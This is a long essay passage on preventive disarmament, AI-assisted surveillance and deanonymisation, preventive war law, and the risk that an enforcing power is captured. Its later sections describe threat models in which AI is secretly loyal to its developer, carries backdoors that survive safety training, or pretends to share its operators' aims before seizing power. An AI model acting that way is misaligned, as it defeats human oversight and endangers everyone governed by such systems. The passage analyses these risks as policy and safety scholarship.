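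Researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their real names on LinkedIn. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each user had written and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users, or 67%, named the wrong person in 25 cases, and made no guess in 86. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

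The agent also tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews from a set that Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. It appears to have named nine correctly and two wrongly, although the researchers had to judge these matches by hand.

Lermen and colleagues ran a more systematic test, in which their system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. When set so that 90% were right, its success fell only from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts. Extending that trend suggests about 27% for 100 million accounts, though this is far beyond the range of the data.

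People who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay hidden, so the success rates may be lower for careful users. But newer models would probably do better, because the researchers used models from around the end of 2025 and found that making a model reason for longer improved its results.

Profiling 8.2 billion people at four dollars each would cost about $33 billion, less than 3% of the Panopticon's yearly price. But the study measured how well AI can identify who wrote something, not how well it can infer what the writer intends to do, which a system for preventing attacks must do. A language model would also have little evidence of a plot if the plotter wrote nothing about it.

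One result seems directly relevant to searches for rare people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, a version of their system could still find 9% of the matches and be right in 90% of its guesses. That would require a false alarm rate of about one in a million. Their test included only about 5,000 accounts without a match, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of 0.02%, at which only about 4% of guesses would be right. The estimate must therefore depend on settings that produced no false alarms in the test. At those settings, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, and confirming a rate of one in a million would take millions of accounts.

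### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Language models can also do this work for a government, unless the companies that make them refuse. Anthropic allowed the U.S. Defense Department to use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human control. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. The disagreement ended a $200 million contract, and the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security.

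Anthropic sued, and on August 27, 2026, California federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the label was not a response to any credible threat. She found that the department was retaliating against the company for publicly criticising the government's position during the contract talks, as Law360 reports in *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order permanently blocked the label and related measures, including an instruction to military contractors not to do even unrelated business with Anthropic. But the department may still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

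The ruling therefore protects a company that refuses to help with mass surveillance, but it does not forbid the surveillance. A government could also run an open-weight model, whose maker cannot refuse. One can reasonably object that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use lawful tools, but a court can approve a programme for years on a doubtful legal basis. A special court had approved the telephone programme about every 90 days since 2006, and the oversight board concluded in 2014 that the statute did not authorise it.

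### How people behave when they may be under surveillance

Surveillance affects innocent people even if it never flags them. Bostrom accepts that people who believe everything is on the record may become more guarded and conventional. The oversight board expected the telephone programme to discourage journalists' sources, whistleblowers and members of advocacy groups. Both are predictions, but researchers have measured some similar effects.

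Penney's *Chilling Effects* studied what people read on Wikipedia before and after the Snowden leaks. He took a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism", and found 48 matching articles. They received over 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at that point.

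The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review of the study in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that views fell immediately by more than 30%. Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia's overall views to check that the drop was not just a general change in traffic. He had also asked 415 people how likely each topic was to raise privacy concerns. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where he was a fellow, adds that traffic fell even further for the most sensitive topics.

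If people were afraid of surveillance, we would expect a sudden drop that is largest for sensitive topics. But the study is not an experiment, and news events may also have affected what people wanted to read that summer. Combined data on mobile and desktop views go back only to 2015, so readers switching to phones could account for some of the fall, although they are unlikely to have all switched in the same month. The counts do not show who stopped reading, but almost none of these readers can have been terrorists, and reading an encyclopedia is legal.

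East Germany had a much more intensive system. In the 1980s, about 1% of its population were unofficial informers for the Stasi, the secret police. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimates how this surveillance affected people after the regime fell.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so comparing heavily watched places with others would be misleading. Each district office decided how intensively to watch its own territory, while the central government in Berlin controlled almost everything else. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared counties on either side of district borders, using only the differences in informers that came from the districts' policies.

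Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch measured the effect of one standard deviation more informers, an increase of more than a third over the average. In their working paper, this increase reduced trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, lowered people's income by €84 a month, and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. It also reduced self-employment and interest in politics. The version published in 2021 also finds persistently lower trust.

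An income loss of €84 a month is about €1,000 a year, several times the $140 that the Panopticon is supposed to cost. Nobody knows whether tags would have a similar effect. Much of the damage in East Germany probably came from informers betraying people they knew, which automatic cameras would not involve. But each tag would also record everyone near its wearer, so the police would still get information through people's friends. Bostrom suggests the Panopticon might increase trust because people would have less reason to fear crime. The Stasi evidence counts against this, though it comes from a dictatorship that watched people to stay in power.

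### Watching laboratories and suppliers

A dominant power could instead watch only the people and companies that handle dangerous things. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of important materials and equipment, and stricter identity checks on customers of biotechnology suppliers. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, so fewer people would need their own synthesis machines.

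If a million people have access to the necessary laboratories and supplies, a check with a 0.1% false alarm rate flags about 1,000 innocent people instead of 8.2 million. If plotters are no more common in this group than elsewhere, it contains only one, and the ratio of innocent people to plotters among those flagged is as bad as before. But if making the weapon requires this access, plotters will try to get it. If 100 of them succeed, the check catches 99 and flags about ten innocent people for each plotter caught. Even at $10,000 per person, watching this group would cost $10 billion a year, less than 1% of the cost of the Panopticon.

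The United States already does some of this. Controls on access to dangerous pathogens became more important after the 2001 anthrax letters. Laboratories that hold these pathogens must now assess whether employees are suitable, and federal agencies vet those employees too. Bostrom points out that countries do not coordinate their rules, so a plotter can look for a country with laxer ones, and that the rules concentrate on physical samples when knowledge and technology are increasingly the greater worry. A dominant power might be able to impose the same rules everywhere, but that would not solve the problem of dangerous knowledge.

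| Threat | Watching laboratories and suppliers | Watching everybody |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur who has to order DNA or equipment | Good chance of noticing the order | Good chance, among many false alarms |
| A trained scientist with legitimate access | May miss work that looks normal | May miss it for the same reason |
| Someone growing a sample obtained years ago | Misses it | May see the work |
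| A weapon made from everyday materials | Misses it | May see the work |
| A cyberattack prepared with a downloaded AI model | Misses it | May see the screen |
| A secret government programme | Misses it if the government protects it | Misses it if the government exempts its staff |

Targeted monitoring is therefore a much better trade-off for weapons that still depend on scarce skills or supplies. It fails for anything like easy nukes, and it would not help with the eleven people's hidden samples unless someone had noticed the group acquiring the pathogen.

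Bostrom mentions intermediate options, such as making only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags, or merely barring them from dangerous equipment. Checking everyone with a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 8.2 million people, and tagging them at $140 each would cost just over $1.1 billion a year. To compile the list, however, the dominant power would first have to examine everyone, at least superficially, and language models are making such checks much cheaper.

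## Who has the right to disarm others

A dominant power that wanted to search laboratories or tag suspects in other countries would need those countries' consent or have to use force. The United Nations Charter bans force between states, with two exceptions. Article 42 lets the Security Council authorise force to maintain or restore peace, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

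The UN Security Council could in principle approve preventive disarmament, since it may act against a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. Approval requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

The UN Charter does not prohibit arresting the eleven people with the pathogen if they live in a coalition country or in a country that invites the coalition's police in. It becomes an obstacle when a government is building the weapon itself or refuses to act against a group on its territory. It was also written for states, so a dominant company or AI system would have no seat in the United Nations and no right of self-defence under Article 51.

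### How soon an attack must be coming

The usual test for striking first comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. In 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the U.S. Secretary of State, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

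Lawyers disagree about how much of this test still applies under the Charter. Middle East Eye summarises an analysis by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who describes three positions. Some lawyers allow force only after an attack has occurred, others also allow it against an imminent attack, and a few allow it against more distant threats, especially threats to a state's existence. Milanovic says most international lawyers find the last position untenable.

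In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's preventive bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It found that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards. The United States voted in favour, and according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), American officials said then that a state's capacity to destroy another state is not enough to justify attacking it.

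The imminence test assumes that a distant threat can be dealt with later. A panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan made this assumption explicit in 2004, when it argued that states with good evidence for preventive action should take it to the Security Council, and that if the Council refused to authorize action, there would "by definition" be time to try something else.

The last chance to stop an attack can come long before the attack is imminent. Suppose the eleven people will finish growing their pathogen in March, hide samples in five cities in April and make their threat in December. March is the last time anyone can find all the samples in one room, but the attack is still nine months away. The *Caroline* test measures only how imminent the attack is.

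Israel relied on this difference in June 2025, when it told the Security Council that it had acted in the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, objects in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that self-defence would be almost the same as preventive war if it no longer required that an attack be expected in the reasonably near future. Gill would want persuasive evidence that the adversary could soon launch a serious attack, had taken concrete steps towards one, and could not be stopped in any other way.

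*United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith 2025) cites American intelligence from early 2025 suggesting that Iran could make weapon-usable uranium within days. But the same reports put Iran at least a year from a warhead that would fit on a ballistic missile, and concluded that it had not decided to build one. Israel attacked again eight months after what it had presented as its last window to act. A government that claims a last window should at least have to name the event that will close it, such as the dispersal of the samples, so that others can check whether that event is about to happen.

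### Judgments on the strikes on Iran

The United States defended its 2025 strikes on Iran as collective self-defence of Israel, so their legality depended largely on whether Israel's own strikes were legal. When the Security Council met on June 22, only Israel clearly supported the American action. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or rejected its legality. European governments mostly avoided the question. The peace research institute SIPRI notes that French President Emmanuel Macron admitted the strikes had no legal framework but saw "a legitimacy" in neutralising Iran's nuclear sites.

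By 2026 the American argument had changed. The U.S. State Department's legal adviser argued in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) that the February attack continued an armed conflict that had never ended, and that a state in such a conflict need not show again that an attack is imminent. The adviser went further in a footnote, arguing that the last effective opportunity to defend against a nuclear attack by a rogue regime comes before that regime has the weapon. The critique in Just Security responds that President Trump had declared an official end to the war in June 2025, and that nobody thinks Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was lawful because the two countries were already in an armed conflict.

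Most international lawyers who commented thought the 2026 attack was illegal. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen describe this broad consensus in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). They had defended Israel's 2025 operation as part of an ongoing war with Iran and its allies, but found the 2026 attack harder to justify, partly because the 2025 operation had set Iran's nuclear programme back. A few scholars disagreed. Rosa Freedman told DW that the strikes were "completely lawful" given the purpose of the Charter and Iran's long record of threats.

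Governments judged the attack on Iran less harshly than lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it within hours, while Germany declined to judge its legality. Belgium's foreign minister said the attack did not comply with international norms but was justified for global security. Spain and Italy said it was illegal, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

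On March 11 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking its neighbours, by 13 votes with China and Russia abstaining. AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reports that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. A Russian draft on the wider crisis failed, according to Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026). The United States had been willing to condemn the attacker in 1981, but in 2026 it was one of the attackers and had a veto.

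Shany and Cohen suggest that some governments were treating the attack as "illegal but legitimate", a description that commentators first applied to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Gill accepts that states sometimes tolerate unlawful force, but only when negotiation has almost no chance and the attacker uses no more force than the emergency requires. He doubts that the 2025 strikes met either condition, because talks were still going on and the targets included military leaders and scientists.

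The governments' mild reactions do not show that they support a new right of disarmament. Gill points out that silence and expressions of understanding do not create new law. Many of these governments also depend on American protection or fear American tariffs, and a dominant power could expect even milder reactions than the United States received.

### Would waiting make things worse?

The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks Webster's test is too strict, though he rejects preventive war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allows a first strike once there is a "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. Walzer thinks Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met these conditions. He contrasts that attack with wars that states fought to preserve the balance of power,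 when a rival had grown stronger but had not yet threatened anyone.

Losing the last chance to act is relevant only to the third condition. Once the eleven people have sent their message, they have shown their intent and finished most of their preparations, so Walzer's account would allow the coalition to attack them without waiting for day thirty. It would not allow an attack on a biologist who is merely able to make the same pathogen, even if this were the last chance to stop her. Nor would it allow an attack on the small state that holds a pathogen only to deter an invasion, unless that state does something to show that it wants more than to be left alone.

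That is a serious limit on preventive disarmament, which targets capability regardless of what its owner intends. Defenders can reply that Walzer was writing about armies, which take time to mobilise and are hard to hide. If one person can make and release a weapon in secret, there may be no clear evidence of intent until an outbreak.

### What if every state had the same right?

David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) argues that a general doctrine of preventive war would make wars too frequent and too easy to justify. If one state may attack a rival because the rival might become dangerous, other states may do the same. Many pairs of rivals would then have grounds for war, and each side's right to strike would make it more threatening to the other.

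Luban makes an exception for rogue states, which have a militaristic ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to act on it. Against such a state, he thinks a very high probability of attack can replace the ordinary test's requirement that the attack be imminent. This handles the last-window case better than the *Caroline* test does, as long as somebody can judge the probability honestly.

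The size of the possible catastrophe matters too. Suppose a permissive rule led to one extra war a year, each killing 100,000 people, and also reduced the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people by 0.01 percentage points. The expected deaths would be equal on both sides:

0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000

If the rule reduced the chance of a pandemic by ten times as much, it would prevent far more deaths than it caused. Nobody knows the real figures, but someone who believes the vulnerable world hypothesis could use Luban's method and reach the opposite conclusion. The result depends on probabilities that governments can easily exaggerate.

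A dominant power might avoid the problem by keeping the right to disarm others for itself. If nobody else could carry out a preventive war successfully, the rule would not produce wars between every pair of rivals. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) makes a related complaint in the case of Iran, arguing that the United States and Israel had defined no doctrine they would let other states use. The dominant power would be the most obvious target of any general rule against actors that may soon do enormous harm. It therefore needs a reason why it alone should have the right, and its strength is not a sufficient reason, since a tyrant could be just as strong.

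### People who have not yet done wrong

Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, and that killing them then does not wrong them. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), he asks how this could apply to the soldiers a preventive war would kill, since their government has not attacked anyone. Many of them will have done nothing to make themselves liable, and some may not know that their leaders are planning anything.

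McMahan allows that some people can be liable before an attack. Leaders conspiring to start an unjust war have already acted wrongly. Soldiers who choose to serve a government likely to use them unjustly may also bear some responsibility, though usually less.

The eleven people are liable by the time they send their threat, and arguably from the moment they agree to make the pathogen. Their landlord, their neighbours, and an honest virologist whom a surveillance system has mistaken for a plotter are not liable. The lack of a later chance to act does not change what any of these people have done, so it cannot make them liable.

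A different justification is that killing an innocent person, though it wrongs that person, may be the lesser evil if it prevents a far greater one. Many philosophers accept this. A raid that killed three neighbours but certainly prevented a pandemic would probably qualify. A policy of raiding on 10% suspicion, which does better in the extortion model when attacks are very cheap, is much harder to defend.

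McMahan's objection is strongest against killing. Locking up dangerous samples, refusing to sell someone a DNA synthesiser or inspecting a laboratory also burdens people who have done no wrong, but governments routinely impose such burdens, for instance at airport security checks. A dominant power that worried about liability would have a strong reason to control materials early rather than attack people later.

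### Permission beforehand and review afterwards

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane think accountability is the missing element. Their paper *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) starts from the human rights of everyone affected, including people in the country under attack and people who would suffer if nobody acted. They accept that preventive force is sometimes right, but they don't trust a state to decide this alone, since it may be mistaken or use the danger as a pretext.

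Under their proposal, a state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to a later review. After the attack, an impartial body would investigate whether the danger had been real and the force proportionate. If not, the attackers would face penalties, such as paying compensation. If the attack was justified, the states that had opposed it would bear some of the costs, which would also penalize blocking a necessary action. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would face similar accountability.

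The extortion model can show what a penalty might achieve. Waiting costs the dominant power 100 if its suspicion is correct, while attacking costs *K*, plus a further expected loss of 50 if the target is armed. Let *F* be the penalty for attacking a target that turns out to have no weapon. Attacking is then cheaper than waiting when the probability that the target is arming is above

(*K* + *F*) / (50 + *F*)

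With *K* at 5, the threshold is 10% without a penalty and 70% with a penalty *F* of 100. A government that expected to be penalized for its mistakes would therefore want much better evidence. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that anyone could collect the penalty, *F* would in effect be 10, and the threshold would fall to 25%.

No coalition could force a dominant power to pay, so the second half of the proposal would work only if that power had some other reason to accept the verdict. It might need local governments to police laboratories, as Bostrom's scheme for stabilising the world would require, and those governments could withdraw their help. If the dominant power is a coalition, its members might be able to punish one another. Before an attack, it could also give other states control of money or computing capacity that it would forfeit if the reviewers found no weapon, although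 it could take these back by force.

Recent practice gives little encouragement. Just Security's critics of the 2026 attack say that the United States and Israel did not seek the Security Council's approval and would not have received the necessary nine votes even without a veto. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) discusses a UN mission's later conclusion that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. That finding concerns how the United States fought, not whether it had a right to attack. It shows that outsiders can investigate a very powerful state, but such findings are worth much less if nobody can penalize the state for them.

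Speed is another difficulty, because inspectors can take months to assess evidence and the last chance to disarm a threatener may pass within a day. States could agree in advance on the evidence that would justify an emergency raid and leave the full review until afterwards. The review would be more important in these cases, because the dominant power would have received the least scrutiny before acting.

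### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. It built on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which had proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards. Any country found carrying out any of these activities by itself would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it intended.

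Baruch added that the authority should be able to punish violators and that no country should have a veto over the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system of control was working. President Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. At the end of the year, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions left the plan with no realistic chance of approval in the Security Council.

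Each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. The table compares their proposals with two other forms of disarmament.

| Arrangement | What happens first | Who loses most if the process stops halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | All states accept international control | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its mines and plants and has no bomb |
| Soviet proposal | The United States destroys its bombs | The United States, which has no inspections to rely on |
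| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Other states renounce the bomb | States without nuclear weapons |
| Disarmament by an exempt dominant power | Weak actors lose their weapons | Weak actors |

The American order had a further advantage for the United States. After destroying its bombs, it would still have had the scientists who built them, and it could probably have rebuilt its arsenal before any other country finished its first bomb. The Soviet Union would have stopped its own research before learning how to build one.

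The order of steps was probably not the only obstacle. Stalin was already building a bomb and may have been unwilling to accept foreign inspectors on any terms. Baruch may also have made the plan easier to reject by insisting that no country could veto punishments, in a body where the United States had more allies than the Soviet Union. Still, the United States had a nuclear monopoly and promised to disarm eventually, and the Soviet Union did not trust the promise. A dominant power that made no such promise would have even less claim to willing cooperation from others.

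Complete reciprocity may be impossible, because a power that gave up all its superiority could no longer enforce the rules. But an enforcer does not need every weapon it denies to others. A coalition that can defeat any army with AI has no obvious need for engineered pathogens, so it could destroy its own stocks and open its laboratories to the same inspectors. The Security Council moved toward such reciprocity in Resolution 487, when it asked Israel to accept the safeguards that Iraq had already accepted. AI itself is a harder case. A dominant power could hand its most capable systems to an international authority, as Acheson and Lilienthal wanted to do with nuclear plants, but states would again have to decide who should give up what first.

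### Living at another's mercy

Suppose the dominant power disarms every other country, then never invades any of them and inspects only what it must. Philosophers in the republican tradition would still object. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being dominated, and domination as being subject to someone who can interfere with your choices at will. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he still depends on his master's mood and has good reason to flatter him. A disarmed country would be in a similar position.

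This objection does not depend on predicting abuse, so the dominant power cannot answer it by pointing to a good record. It also explains why a frightened government might reasonably refuse to give up its pathogen and rely on the dominant power's goodwill, even if offered generous terms.

The reply is that people without protection from mass-casualty weapons are also at someone's mercy. If a stranger can release a pathogen that would kill a billion people, their lives depend on the stranger's choice, even if the stranger never releases it. Pettit's theory is compatible with this reply, because he counts domination by private people as well as by governments, and wants a state strong enough to prevent the private kind. The eleven people hold their power without anyone's consent, and voters cannot remove them.

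The two kinds of dependence differ in scope. Someone with a pathogen can kill people or extort concessions from a government, but cannot easily decide where people work, what they read or whom they meet. A dominant power with inspectors and tags everywhere could interfere in all of this. But there may be thousands of potential attackers, and a person who escapes one remains exposed to the rest.

Pettit argues that law need not dominate people if they can control how officials use their power and can contest decisions effectively. A disarmed country would therefore need to be able to challenge an inspection or an attack before an arbiter the dominant power did not appoint, and winning would have to change what that power did. A promise of fair inspections would not be enough. Without a way to mount such challenges, disarmament might make the country's people safer but less free, and they could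 reasonably disagree about whether to accept it.

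## Who controls the power that disarms and watches

A disarmed country has to worry about who will run the dominant coalition in the future as well as who runs it now. Even if the coalition's current leaders want only to prevent pandemics, they could lose an election or fall to a coup, and their successors would inherit the inspectors, the weapons and the recordings.

### How prevention concentrates power

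Disarming other states removes rivals that might resist a bad government or show its people an alternative. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states needed successors who still believed in the system in order to last, but had to either expose those people to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind freer countries. A regime without rivals could keep its future leaders isolated. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, people harmed by a world government also could not escape its policies by moving abroad.

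Surveillance also lets the enforcer learn about its opponents at home. A system that can find a pathogen plot can also find a strike committee or an opposition party, usually more easily, because political movements need more people. If the system has an independent 5% chance of detecting each member of a group, it has a 43% chance of detecting at least one of eleven plotters and a more than 99% chance of detecting at least one of 100 dissidents.

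Human officers could use up almost half of the High-tech Panopticon's budget, so a government would have a strong reason to replace them with AI. But human officers might also refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. In August 1991, the leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, as Bostrom mentions in a note. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which an AI police force trained to obey whoever was in charge might well have done.

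### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for the danger that a later ruler could switch on a surveillance system that an earlier government had built and left mostly unused. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police activate only with a warrant and use lawfully for years. The cameras would be difficult to remove, and people in power might later use them against residents out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

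Bostrom replies that waiting could be worse. If somebody published an easy recipe for mass destruction and no system was ready, frightened governments would improvise. They might imprison anyone they estimated, from unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. A well-intentioned system begun in calmer times could make such measures unnecessary and so might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. Bostrom thinks the protection might be worth it even if the system increased that risk.

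The reply assumes that a frightened government would keep the safeguards of a system built in calm times. The government might remove them, which would be much quicker than building a system from nothing. Bostrom also accepts that somebody could subvert a good project while building it, that flaws might appear only after a long period of normal use, and that other governments might copy the surveillance without the safeguards. His argument is most convincing for systems that take years to build and reveal little about individuals, such as sewage testing for new pathogens.

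### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how somebody might seize this kind of power. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to use such AI for a coup. The table lists the main routes and what has made each one difficult until now.

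| Route | How it would work | What has made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Military AI obeys one leader, even when the orders are illegal | Soldiers can refuse |
| Secret loyalty | A developer builds AI that serves the developer while appearing to serve the state | It takes a lot of technical work, which colleagues would notice |
| Hacking | A small group with the best cyber capabilities takes over military robots | Armed forces still consist mostly of people |
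| Secret build-up | An automated company designs and makes its own weapons | Building an army takes many workers and a long time |
| Political takeover | An elected leader uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and legal attacks on opponents | Officials can resist, resign or inform the public |

A coup would not require control of the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. An elected leader might not need any soldiers. Governments have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce minor laws strictly against opponents and ignore them for everyone else.

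Secret loyalty could spread from one AI model to the next without further human help. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal. That model would help design its successors, so the loyalty could pass through several generations before an army bought one. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they met a secret trigger, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. This is evidence that behaviour built into a model can stay hidden, but not that one executive could corrupt a whole army's systems unnoticed.

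A programme of preventive disarmament would make several of these routes easier by restricting the most capable AI to a few people, justifying secrecy, and giving leaders an emergency that might never end. Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. Preventing mass destruction is probably the best reason anyone could give for that exception.

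### Could a captured regime last forever?

The worst totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. He thinks the greatest dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for such a government.

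AI could solve the succession problem because a regime run by AI might not need successors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that human institutions drift because people die, change their minds and interpret their founders differently. An AI regime could store an exact statement of its goals in many places, correct copying errors, and restore an earlier version of any system whose behaviour had begun to change. They conclude that AGI would make it technically feasible to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. For this to happen, somebody would first have to gain nearly uncontested power and want to fix the future in this way.

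*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* suggests that rulers' plans for their descendants usually fail within a few generations, because genetic chance makes heirs unlike the founders. A commenter replies that a regime might use genetic engineering to make its subjects more docile. The objection about heirs applies to human dynasties, so it has little force against a regime that entrusts its goals to machines. A struggle among the founders over what those goals should be might be a more serious problem.

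### If a misaligned AI held the power

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could also end up in control. Forethought warns that coup leaders might unknowingly rely on AI systems that only pretended to share their aims. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. Even without a coup, something similar could happen to a well-meaning coalition that let AI run its surveillance and disarmament.

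Disarmed states could do little to resist such a system. Even a hidden pathogen would give them no leverage over an AI that did not need people or care about them.

The coalition could guard against this by using AI systems from several independent developers, as Forethought recommends for designing military systems. A flaw in one developer's models would be less likely to affect all of the coalition's systems. But a coalition that had shut down every rival AI project might have only one developer left.

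### An illustrative comparison over 100 years

Prevention may exchange some of the risk of catastrophe for a risk of tyranny. Suppose that without it the world has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is then

1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18.1%

Suppose a preventive system cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.05%, but adds a 0.1% yearly risk that somebody captures the system permanently. The two risks together come to 13.9% over the century, so prevention is better. If the yearly risk of capture is 0.2%, the total is 22.1% and prevention is worse. Prevention breaks even at a capture risk of 0.15% a year, but nobody can estimate these risks nearly that precisely.

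Caplan's estimate of 5% over a thousand years is about 0.005% a year, a twentieth of the lower capture risk used here. But Caplan was estimating the risk for the world in general, and a world that had already disarmed most states and put everyone under surveillance would presumably be at greater risk.

Adding the two risks together treats permanent tyranny and catastrophe as equally bad. When the total is 13.9%, tyranny accounts for about two thirds of it. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is more than about 1.45 times as bad as a catastrophe should therefore reject even this version of prevention. That is not an extreme view if the catastrophe kills 15% of humanity, because the survivors could rebuild.

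The answer also changes if people could overthrow the tyranny. Suppose a temporary tyranny is a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. Even with a capture risk of 0.2% a year, prevention would then be as bad as about an 8% chance of catastrophe, much less than 18.1%.

If the dangerous period is short, much depends on what happens to the system afterwards. Suppose good vaccines and other defences end the risk of catastrophe after 20 years, and the system carries a 0.1% risk of permanent capture each year it exists.

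| Situation | Total risk without prevention | Total risk with prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Danger lasts 100 years, capture risk 0.1% | 18.1% | 13.9% |
| Danger lasts 100 years, capture risk 0.2% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| Danger lasts 20 years, system stays for 100 | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Danger lasts 20 years, system closes after 20 | 3.9% | 3.0% |

These figures understate the risk of going without the system, because they assume that a world without it has no risk of permanent tyranny. Bostrom's reply about panic suggests one source of that risk. If going without a calmly built system meant a 0.05% yearly risk that a frightened government would build a worse one and somebody would capture it, the total risk without prevention would also be 22.1%, so prevention would be no worse than doing nothing, even with a capture risk of 0.2%.

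### Releasing only what a purpose needs

One way to reduce the risk of capture is structured transparency, a set of technical and institutional rules that release only the information needed for a stated purpose, and only to people entitled to it. Suppose the police want to find everyone who has bought three particular items from three different suppliers. The suppliers could encrypt their customer lists and compare them without decrypting them, instead of giving the police all their customer records. If each supplier has a million customers and 40 people appear on all three lists, the police learn those 40 names and nothing about anyone else.

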